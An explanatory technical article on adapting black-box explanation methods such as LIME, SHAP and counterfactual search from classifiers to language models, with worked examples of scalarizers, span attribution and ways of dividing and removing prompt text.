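# Black-box explanation of text generators: adapting LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search to language models and chatbots

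## How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search explain a classifier

Black-box explanation methods account for a machine-learning model's output by changing the input and recording how the output changes. They require only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, not access to the model's weights, gradients or internal activations, so they work even on commercial models whose owners keep the internals private. The best known, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, date from roughly 2014 to 2017. Their inventors built them for classifiers, such as spam filters, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of labels and usually attach a probability to each label. Researchers have since been adapting them to chatbots and the language models behind them, which generate text instead. Understanding these adaptations requires understanding the original methods, which are simple enough to work through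 by hand.

For example, a sentiment classifier might read a short review and return P(positive), the probability that the review is favourable. It returns 0.1 for "not good". Deleting "not" leaves "good", which gets 0.9, and deleting "good" leaves "not", which gets 0.4. Empty text gets 0.5. The classifier labels a text positive when the probability is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The question is why it labels "not good" negative.

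### Leave-one-out

The most obvious method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, is to remove each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. A word's attribution score, which expresses its contribution, is the output for the full text minus the output without that word. The score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for "good".

The second figure looks odd because "good" is a favourable word and on its own raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The cause is the interaction between the two words. "Not" alone changes the output by −0.1 and "good" alone by +0.4, so if the effects simply added up, "not good" would score 0.8. It scores 0.1, so the interaction effect is −0.7. Leave-one-out includes the full −0.7 in both words' scores, which therefore sum to −1.1, although the whole text scores only 0.4 below the empty one. In their survey *Explainability for Large Language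 Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that the removal strategy treats input features as independent and ignores the correlations among them.

Leave-one-out can also understate a word's importance. If either of two words in a review would suffice for the positive label, removing one changes little, and both may score near zero.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, on the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave roughly linearly near one particular input. LIME represents the text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. It then switches random subsets of the ones to zero, which deletes those words, and queries the classifier on each altered text, called a perturbation. It gives more weight to perturbations that are closer to the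 original and fits a linear model to the weighted results. This linear model is the surrogate, a simple stand-in for the black box, and its coefficients are the attribution scores.

In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier's probability of one chosen label, $x$ for the original text and $g$ for a candidate surrogate, LIME picks

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

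Here $z$ runs over the perturbed texts, and $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros that describes each one. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures distance (cosine distance, for text) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues forbid surrogates with non-zero coefficients for more than $K$ words, because people can't take in an explanation with hundreds of words. If there are several labels, LIME explains each separately.

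"Not good" has only four versions, so no sampling is necessary. If all four get equal weight, the fitted coefficients are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", and the surrogate predicts 0.275 for the full text, above the true 0.1. If the full text instead gets weight 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the coefficients become −0.66 and −0.16. As the weight of the empty text shrinks to zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. Whether "good" counts for or against the positive label therefore depends on which versions the analyst treats as close to the full text, even though the classifier is the same.

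This sensitivity extends beyond toy cases. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. For longer texts, sampling is another source of variation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of LIME's uncertainty, warns that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting.

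LIME is still useful despite these problems, because it can reveal flaws that accuracy scores miss. In one of the original demonstrations, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME's explanation of a single prediction gave prominence to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier should not have been deployed, even though its accuracy was high.

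### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods shared one form. Each explains an output as a base value plus one score for every feature present (a feature, for a text classifier, is typically a word). What differed was how the methods arrived at the scores. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that the scores ought to have:

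- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features accompany it, the feature's score does not fall.

Only one set of scores satisfies all three, and game theorists had known it since the 1950s as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the application of that rule to a model's inputs. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

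$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change that $i$ makes when it is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a word makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of the words.

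| Order of arrival | Change when "not" joins | Change when "good" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The averages add up to −0.4, the change from the empty text (0.5) to the full text (0.1). The −0.7 that comes from the two words' interaction is split equally between them.

They are also the coefficients that LIME produced with equal weights, a coincidence of the two-word case. The general connection runs through what Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP. They proved that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

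$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number present. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the surrogate through both points. It is also symmetric, so a text with one word left counts as much as a text with one word missing, whereas LIME discounts the nearly empty text as remote.

Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because a text of $M$ words has $2^M$ subsets, which for twenty words means more than a million queries. In practice, people estimate the values by sampling random word orders or by fitting the Kernel SHAP regression to a selection of subsets.

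*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, points out that the uniqueness theorem applies to a given function $v$ and leaves the choice of $v$ open. That choice determines how to treat a word as "absent". The example above deletes the word. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$, and suggest approximating it by assuming that features are independent, which words in a sentence plainly are not. Other users substitute a neutral value, but Zhao and colleagues report that it remains unclear how to pick the right one. Different choices of $v$ give different Shapley values, and each set of values is the only one that satisfies the three properties for its own $v$.

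*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) turns this observation into a scheme that covers 26 methods. Each method results from three decisions: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to condense the results into a score for each feature. For "not good", leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all delete words and explain P(positive), so they differ only in how they condense the results into scores.

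### Counterfactual search

Another tradition does not use scores. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) considered classifiers that keep online advertisements off web pages with adult content. An advertiser or publisher who asks why a page was blocked learns little from a list of thousands of word weights. They therefore defined an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them changes the label, but removing only some of them does not.

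Checking every combination of words is impractical for documents of ordinary length, so they proposed a heuristic search. It starts by deleting each word on its own. Any deletion that flips the label goes on the list of explanations. From the rest, the search picks the deletion that moved the classifier's score furthest towards a flip, tries deleting each remaining word along with it, and repeats. It skips every combination that contains an explanation already on the list. For linear classifiers, the first explanation it finds is one of the smallest possible, but this isn't guaranteed for other classifiers. The search needs a score because a label alone doesn't show whether a deletion has brought the text closer to the boundary.

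The counterfactual search finishes quickly on "not good". Deleting "not" changes P(positive) to 0.9 and flips the label. Deleting "good" changes it to 0.4, so the label stays negative. The search discards the only larger set, which contains both words, because deleting "not" alone is enough to flip the label. The counterfactual explanation is therefore the single word "not".

The advertising study, which used 25,706 web pages, also showed why it is useful to explain individual documents. Martens and Provost ranked the vocabulary by the weights of a linear classifier and counted how many of the top words they needed to explain the test pages. They needed more than 2,000 to explain even half the pages, although a single explanation typically contained about a dozen words. Some of those words looked innocent, such as "welcome" and "enter", which appeared because many adult sites open with a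 page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

Wachter and colleagues came to counterfactuals from European data protection law and the question of what a person can demand to know about an automated decision. Their standard example is a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns something to act on, and the bank need not reveal how its model works. They look for the "closest possible world" with the desired outcome, and find it by minimising

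$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

over altered inputs $x'$. The first term measures how far the model's output is from the target $y'$ and the second how far $x'$ has strayed from the original $x$. The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target. For $d$ they suggest adding up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, which favours solutions that change few features.

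The optimiser that Wachter and colleagues used follows the model's gradients, so this search is not strictly a black-box method, despite the paper's title. It also suits incomes, which can vary continuously, better than words, which are either present or absent. In one of their experiments, a variable for race could only be 0 or 1, but the optimiser proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until they restricted it to the two valid ones. Still, their formulation allows any change to the input, whereas Martens and Provost allow only removal, and it makes explicit that someone has to choose a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues add that the nearest counterfactual is not always the most helpful, and that several different ones may serve a person better.

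### Different answers to different questions

The three methods explain the same classifier and the same two words differently. Leave-one-out scores "not" at −0.8 and "good" at −0.3, where each score is the probability with the word minus the probability without it. The Shapley values, −0.45 and +0.05, are each word's fair share of the difference in probability between this text and an empty one. Counterfactual search returns "not", the smallest deletion that changes the label. All three are correct, but it would be a mistake to read the +0.05 as meaning that deleting "good" lowers the probability, since deleting it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4.

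Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that the difference matters most when explaining a decision. In one of their models, which has three yes-or-no features, the third feature has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the others, but doesn't affect the decision because the others already put the score past the threshold. In another example, the third feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero because its positive and negative effects cancel in the average, yet removing it reverses the decision. Provost helped develop the original counterfactual method, so the comparison is not neutral, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

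They found a similar pattern when they used real data from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, to simulate a system that refuses loans above a certain risk of default. For one refused applicant, they treated loan amount and income as the only two things the applicant could change. Changing either would have secured the loan, and SHAP, applied to the decision, scored each at 0.5. They then made the system slightly stricter, so that the applicant would have had to change both, but the SHAP scores stayed at 0.5 each.

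An advantage of weights is that they rank everything in the input, including what mattered only a little. This ranking allows a simple test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model. The test removes words in ranked order, most important first, and plots how far the output has moved from its original value after each removal. If the ranking is good, this plot, called a perturbation curve, should climb early. Removing "not" first moves P(positive) by 0.8, and removing "good" as well leaves it 0.4 from where it started. In the reverse order, the distances are 0.3 and 0.4. With the share of words removed on the horizontal axis and the points joined by straight lines, the area is 0.5 under the first curve and 0.25 under the second.

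*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), which adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text, calls this area AUPC (area under the perturbation curve) and measures it over only the first 20% of tokens removed. A higher AUPC is better. The measure depends only on the order in which tokens are removed. When tokens are ranked by the size of their scores, leave-one-out and SHAP tie because both put "not" first, however much their scores differ. There are also doubts about what a model's behaviour on text with words removed proves.

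### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. A token's log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The log probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4 and log probability −0.92 (in natural logarithms). The system usually samples each token, drawing at random according to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors likely tokens. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the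 temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

Some providers return log probabilities along with the text. Many commercial interfaces return only the text (called text-only access here), so even the probability of the response is unavailable.

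### What a classifier supplies and a generator does not

The first problem with applying these methods to a text generator is that it outputs text, while the methods need a single number to explain. Every calculation above subtracts one value of P(positive) from another or fits a line to such values, which can't be done directly with text. Someone has to supply a scalarizer, a function that turns a response into a number, and the explanation is then about that number.

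Older classifiers also have a fixed list of features. In Martens and Provost's method, deleting a word sets its count to zero, and the result is still a valid input. A prompt, however, is a sequence in which order and grammar matter. Its units could be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents, and removing one may leave a kind of text that was rare in the model's training data. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes four obstacles to using counterfactuals on generators, including how to divide the text into units and what to put in place of a removed unit.

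The toy classifier always returns 0.9 for "good", but a model that samples can give different responses to the same prompt. A difference between the responses to the original prompt and a perturbed one may therefore not be caused by the perturbation. Goethals and colleagues conclude that the question must instead be how a change to the prompt alters the probability that the output has a given characteristic.

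Last, a classifier has a small set of alternatives. If the labels are positive and negative, "why negative?" can only mean "why negative rather than positive?", and any change that flips the label is the kind the user was looking for. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Nearly every change to a prompt will alter the wording somewhere, which by itself explains nothing, so a user who asks "why this response?" has to name the foil, the other response they had in mind.

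## Turning a generated answer into a number

The easiest response to explain is a single token, because a language model predicting one token is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. The SHAP software library's tutorial *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats GPT-2's k most likely next words as k classes and explains each one. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, a model given the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigned the next token "No" a log probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out can explain that number just as they explain P(positive).

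Longer responses can be turned into a number in two ways. Rescoring computes the probability the model assigns to the original response given the changed prompt, so it requires access to the model's probabilities. Regenerating has the model write a new response to the changed prompt and measures how similar it is to the original, which works with text-only access.

### Rescoring the original response

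When probabilities are available, MExGen, the method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explains the average log probability of the response's tokens:

$$S(x;y^o,f)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y^o_t\mid y^o_{<t},\,x;\,f\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, changed or unchanged, $f$ is the model, and $y^o$ is the original response, which has $\ell$ tokens. At each position $t$, the model receives the prompt and the original tokens before $t$ ($y^o_{<t}$), and one reads off the probability of the original token at $t$ without generating new text. If $\ell=1$, the sum has a single term, $\log p(y^o_1\mid x)$, which is the log probability of the predicted label, so the formula includes the classifier as a special case.

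Suppose a prompt contains a question about when the train leaves, a timetable entry and an instruction to use everyday words. The chatbot replies "It leaves at 8". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Prompt | "It" | "leaves" | "at" | "8" | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.135 |
| Without the timetable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.684 |
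| Without the instruction | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.828 |

Leave-one-out gives the timetable a score of 0.549 and the instruction 0.693. The chatbot would only paraphrase its answer without the instruction ("It departs at 8"), but it might give the wrong time without the timetable ("It leaves at 9"). The instruction still scores higher because log probability measures how much a unit contributed to the exact wording of the answer, so a paraphrase can lower it more than an error does.

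Other implementations use slightly different numbers. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the explainability library Captum, which adds up the log probabilities instead of averaging them. Since $\ell$ is the same for every version of the prompt, this multiplies all the leave-one-out or Shapley scores by $\ell$ without changing their order. Averaging matters when comparing scores between a short response and a long one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) converts the probability $p$ of the whole response to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear surrogate suits an unbounded number better than one confined between 0 and 1. For a long response, $p$ is so small that $1-p$ is practically 1, so the result is almost exactly the summed log probability.

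Getting these probabilities can be difficult. Some interfaces report only the few likeliest tokens at each position, and a perturbation that removes something important can push the original token off that list. The probability is then missing where the effect is largest, so MExGen's log-probability version assumes access to scores for the whole vocabulary. An interface that reports the log probability of every input token also works, because one can append the response to the prompt and read off its log probabilities. The MExGen experiments used such an interface for IBM's Granite-3.3. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude returned no log probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini returned only the top few. In *ICX360*, which describes an explanation toolkit that includes MExGen, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) call access to output probabilities "dark-grey-box" and reserve "truly black-box"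 for access to text alone.

### Comparing a new response with the original

With text alone, the simplest scalarizer is 1 if the response stays the same and 0 if it changes. This is crude even for a single token, since it only registers a change in the likeliest one, and nearly useless for a long response, whose wording almost any edit will alter. MExGen therefore uses graded measures of similarity, each of which relies on a separate, smaller model:

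- Embedding similarity: an embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
- BERTScore: a language model computes a vector for each token in its context. The measure pairs up the tokens of the two responses by similarity and scores how well they match.
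- BARTScore: this is the log-probability formula above, applied to an auxiliary model that receives the new response in place of the prompt. The score is high if that model would be likely to produce the original response from the new one.
- Entailment odds: a natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, estimates the log odds that the new response follows from the original.

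Checking entailment in only one direction can give a vague answer a high score. "It leaves at some point" follows from "It leaves at 8", but it omits the time the user wanted. The MExGen experiments therefore ran the inference model in both directions and took the geometric mean of the two probabilities. This made entailment the most compute-intensive of the four measures, while embedding similarity needed the least compute. None of them adds much to the total, because the scoring models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and most of the compute goes to querying the model being explained. Each of those queries also takes longer when the model regenerates its response, because it has to write the response token by token, whereas it can rescore an existing one in a single pass.

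"It departs at 8" and "It leaves at 9" each differ in one word from the original reply, "It leaves at 8". Of the four measures, only entailment directly targets the difference that matters to a passenger. The first reply and the original imply each other, while the second contradicts the original. Embedding similarity may well rate both as close to the original, since all three are short sentences about a departure time. BERTScore matches three tokens of "It leaves at 9" exactly and pairs the 9 with the 8, another digit in the same position. BARTScore ought to penalise the wrong digit, but it averages the penalty over all the tokens, so the penalty nearly disappears in a long response. These expectations are based on how the measures work, as the MExGen experiments did not isolate such pairs. An inference model can also get numbers wrong.

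Paraphrases are also a problem when the answer is regenerated. A diagram in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* illustrates the procedure with a question about where Beyoncé was born. The original response, "She was born and raised in Houston", scores 1.0 against itself. A perturbed prompt yields "She was born in Houston", which answers the question equally well but scores only 0.4. "Not in the context", which is close to a refusal, scores 0.01.

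Regenerating the answer also misses changes in token probabilities that don't alter the text. The MExGen experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of "8" from 0.9 to 0.6. Greedy decoding still picks "8", so every text-only scalarizer records no change, even though the token's log probability falls by 0.41.

### How much the choice matters

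*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* tested whether the scalarizer affects the explanation by explaining the same responses with each scalarizer and comparing the results. The main comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The second is cosine similarity between the scores themselves. The experiments applied MExGen's versions of LIME and SHAP to DistilBART, which summarised news articles, and Flan-T5-Large, which answered questions about short passages. In the table, "text-only" means the four measures above and a variant of BARTScore that imitates the SHAP library.

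| Setting | BERTScore and embedding similarity, rank correlation | Log probability and text-only, rank correlation | Log probability and text-only, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, LIME version | 0.91 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Summaries, SHAP version | 0.90 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Questions, LIME version | 0.82 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Questions, SHAP version | 0.88 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.77–0.81 |

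BERTScore and embedding similarity are close to interchangeable, and log probability is the outlier in every setting. Rescoring the original output and regenerating a new one are both defensible, but they can rank the parts of the same prompt quite differently. Rescoring measures how much each part contributed to the likelihood of the exact wording, while regenerating shows which parts have to stay in the prompt for the output to remain similar.

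Procedure seems to separate the measures more than formula does. For the summaries, BARTScore used DistilBART itself as its auxiliary model, so BARTScore and log probability applied nearly the same formula to the same model. BARTScore gave the model the new summary as input, while log probability gave it the altered article. Yet BARTScore had the lowest correlation with log probability of all the measures. The text-only measures also all compare the same pairs of responses, and they all show no change when a perturbation leaves the response unchanged.

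The cosine column suggests that the disagreement is less serious for question answering than the rank correlations imply. Large scores dominate a cosine, whereas a rank correlation counts every unit equally. The scalarizers probably agree on the few words that contain the answer and disagree about the order of the many words that hardly matter. For summaries, which draw on more of the article, even the cosines are modest. These numbers come from two small models, with 306 million and 770 million parameters, so they may not hold for a current chatbot.

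The two procedures can give quite different explanations of the same output. *Text to Text Explanation*, an example in the SHAP library's documentation, explains a one-sentence summary of an article about the new chairman of the Welsh Rugby Union, first with the summariser's own log odds and then as if only text were available. For the summary's first word, "New", the log odds rank the passage "succeeding deposed David Pickering following governing body elections" first, which makes sense. The text-only version would mislead a reader, because it ranks that passage second, behind one about three players who had moved to a French club. The two runs divided the article slightly differently, so the scalarizer may not account for the whole difference.

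The MExGen experiments also computed perturbation curves, using several of the scalarizers in turn to measure change. Explanations generally did best when the same scalarizer was used to produce and grade them, so a good grade partly reflects that match. Log probability did well whichever scalarizer was used for grading, so the paper recommends it where it is available. Where it isn't, BERTScore came closest to it, with embedding similarity about as good. The recommendation makes sense for someone who wants a general-purpose ranking. But if only the facts in the response matter, as in the train example, a measure that also responds to wording picks up differences the user doesn't care about.

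### Explaining part of a response

A single number for a long response can also hide the effect the user cares about. Suppose a model gives a 200-token answer but would refuse if one sentence were removed from the prompt. Removing that sentence lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.01, which reduces the summed log probability by 4.5. The remaining 199 tokens may hardly change, because rescoring conditions them on the answer's opening and a model that has begun to answer usually continues. Removing a different sentence might make every token just 3% less probable. This lowers the sum by 6.1, so that sentence ranks higher, even though the model would still answer without it. Regenerating the response would reveal the refusal, but only once refusing had become the most likely continuation.

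A better target in this case is the opening alone, which need not be one the model produced. Token Highlighter, another method in the toolkit that Wei and colleagues describe, scores how much each part of a prompt contributes to the likelihood of a stock opening, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this". It relies on gradients, so it isn't a black-box method, but its target works equally well with rescoring.

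Effects can also cancel when they are summed across the words of an answer. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt describing Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and explained the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The Shapley values for "Palm Coast" were +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Their sum is −0.07, the smallest of any feature, although the city had the largest effect on both golf and hiking. "Lawyer" has the largest sum, +0.59. Someone who saw only the sums would conclude that the city was irrelevant to Dave's hobbies.

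The SHAP library avoids such cancellation by explaining every output token separately. In SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, the input is "I know many people who are Russian." and the user supplies the output, "They love their vodka!" The word "Russian" scores +2.648 for "vodka" and −0.488 for "They". When "American" replaces "Russian", it scores −0.519 for "vodka". The scores measure relative changes, and even with "Russian" in the input, the model gives "vodka" a probability of only about 0.1%.

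The drawback of scoring every input token against every output token is the number of scores. Eight input tokens and five output tokens give 40 scores for this short exchange, and a page of text would give many thousands. Wei and colleagues object that token-level scores split words into fragments and that separate explanations for each output token prevent a cohesive view of the whole. The second objection concerns presentation more than content, because Shapley values are additive. Adding up a word's scores over all the output tokens gives its score for the summed log probability of the response. For "Russian" the total is +2.23. The individual scores can't be recovered from the total. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* used this summing step to compare the library with MExGen.

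A span is a phrase or sentence that the user selects, between a single token and the whole response in length. To explain a span from token $i$ to token $j$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use its probability given the prompt and the response so far, $p(y^o_i,\dots,y^o_j\mid x,\,y^o_{<i})$. Selecting "8" in the train example reverses the earlier ranking. The timetable now scores log 0.9 − log 0.1 = 2.20 and the instruction scores 0, because the number no longer measures the choice of verb.

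A high score here means that a passage caused the model to make the statement, whether or not the passage supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence in a document and makes a false claim as a result, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method should identify that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

However, because the response so far is fixed, a span's score captures the prompt's direct influence but leaves out influence that passes through earlier parts of the response. Suppose the prompt contains a timetable and a cancellation notice, and the reply is "The 8 o'clock train is cancelled. The next one leaves at 9". If the user selects the second sentence, removing the notice changes its score little, because the first sentence stays in place and still mentions the cancellation. Yet without the notice, the model would have recommended the 8 o'clock train.

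Spans are harder to score with text-only access. A regenerated response may be organised differently and contain no counterpart to the selected sentence. One workaround is to test whether the new response as a whole entails that sentence, although the result again depends on the inference model. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) write that strictly text-only attribution "remains largely unexplored". Their method explains a response without rescoring or regenerating it. They collect prompts and responses from the model in advance and train a surrogate to score how well a prompt and a response fit together, using mismatched pairs as counterexamples. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that fit the selected output sentences well, so that the remaining prompt sentences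 fit them badly. Once trained, this network needs no further queries to the model. They describe this as observational attribution, not causal modelling. The network could pick a sentence because such sentences usually accompany such outputs, even if the model did not rely on it this time.

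## Dividing the prompt and removing its parts

A scalarizer determines which number to explain, but leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP also need a list of units and a rule for removing them. For "not good", the units were the two words, and removing a word meant deleting it. There are more ways to divide a prompt and remove its parts, and each choice can change the scores. The instruction "Suggest a dinner without nuts" is short enough to try most of these options by hand.

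### From tokens to sentences

Tokens are the smallest units. They require no linguistic analysis, and every piece of the prompt, including punctuation, gets a score. But token boundaries depend on the model's vocabulary and can split a word. If "unsalted" consists of the tokens "un" and "salted", deleting "un" reverses the word's meaning instead of removing the word.

Whole words avoid this problem, but they often depend on each other. "Without" and "nuts" express a single restriction, and deleting either word removes it. Leave-one-out therefore counts the loss of the restriction twice, as it did with the interaction in "not good".

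Treating "without nuts" as one phrase gives the restriction one score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* finds phrases with a dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The links form a tree, usually with the main verb at its root. The algorithm starts at the root and checks the length of each branch. It keeps a short enough branch as a phrase and divides a longer one in the same way. A second pass merges leftover fragments, for example an article with its noun. If the maximum is three words and the parser attaches "without nuts" to "dinner", the instruction becomes "Suggest", "a dinner" and "without nuts". Scoring whole phrases loses detail, because a single score for "without nuts, dairy or shellfish" doesn't separate the effects of the three foods on the suggestion.

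Sentences are coarser still, but dropping one usually leaves grammatical text, although a later "it" may no longer refer to anything. Using sentences also takes less computation. For an 800-word prompt with 40 sentences, leave-one-out needs 800 altered prompts if the units are words and 40 if they are sentences. MExGen starts with large units and divides only the ones that score highest. Units can also be larger than a sentence, such as a paragraph, a retrieved document or a turn in a conversation.

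When an explanation mixes units of different sizes, a sentence can outscore a word merely because it is longer. The MExGen experiments divided each unit's score by its number of tokens before ranking the units for perturbation curves, so a 20-token sentence with a score of 0.4 would rank below a one-token word with a score of 0.1. Readers seem to have no strong preference about size. In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations that broke the most important sentences into phrases and 44% preferred whole sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

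MExGen lets the user exclude punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deployed the chatbot) from the units it scores. The excluded parts stay in every perturbation. This saves queries, but if a system prompt causes a refusal, the explanation can't show it.

### Content words as concepts

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduced ConceptX, which scores only the words that carry most of the meaning. A "concept" is a single content word, such as a noun, verb or adjective. ConceptX picks out candidates with a parser, then looks them up in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. It treats words with more connections as richer in meaning, but usually keeps all the candidates. Function words such as "a" and "of" stay in every perturbation. Scoring only content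 words halves the computation time.

To test whether ConceptX finds the cause of a biased response, Amara and colleagues created 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases on each of three models. TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for tokens, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of the gap arises because ConceptX ranks only content words. The example has about four, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half the time. Still, TokenSHAP did worse than a random ranking of all eight words, which would succeed in a quarter of cases.

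ConceptX uses embedding similarity as its scalarizer, so the user can compare each new response with a chosen word, such as "woman", instead of with the original response. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often with this comparison as with the original response. However, the user has to suspect a particular bias in advance.

Because ConceptX scores only content words, in the dinner example it would score "suggest", "dinner" and "nuts" but not "without", the word that determines whether the meal may contain nuts. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss negation, and they see the effect in an experiment on film reviews. They deleted the word that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. For explanations of Gemma-3-4B, the average change was 0.333 with TokenSHAP and 0.281 with the version of ConceptX that also deletes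 words. For Mistral-7B, ConceptX was slightly ahead, at 0.247 against 0.236. They suggest that Gemma relies more on words such as "not" and "without". However, a separate sentiment classifier measured the changes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what Gemma relies on.

### Four ways to remove a word

The simplest way to remove a unit is to delete it. A second is to replace it with a symbol such as "[MASK]" or an ellipsis. A third is infilling, in which a small language model predicts a word for the gap. This is usually BERT, a 2018 model trained to predict hidden words. A fourth is to have a large language model rewrite the text so that it no longer contains the unit's meaning. This table applies all four methods to the word "without". The altered prompts and responses are invented but plausible.

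| Removal | Altered prompt | Possible response | What if the user had … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Suggest a dinner nuts | A nut roast | left the word out? |
| Mask | Suggest a dinner [MASK] nuts | "With or without nuts?" | visibly hidden the word? |
| Infilling | Suggest a dinner with nuts | Chicken with cashews | used a more common word here? |
| Rewriting | Suggest a dinner. Nuts are fine. | Lentil soup | had no objection to nuts? |

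Suppose the original response was also lentil soup. "Without" then scores zero if the method rewrites the prompt and high if it infills. Neither score is wrong, because removing the objection to nuts is different from requesting them. The choice of unit also matters. Deleting the whole phrase "without nuts" leaves "Suggest a dinner", which tests much the same change as the rewrite.

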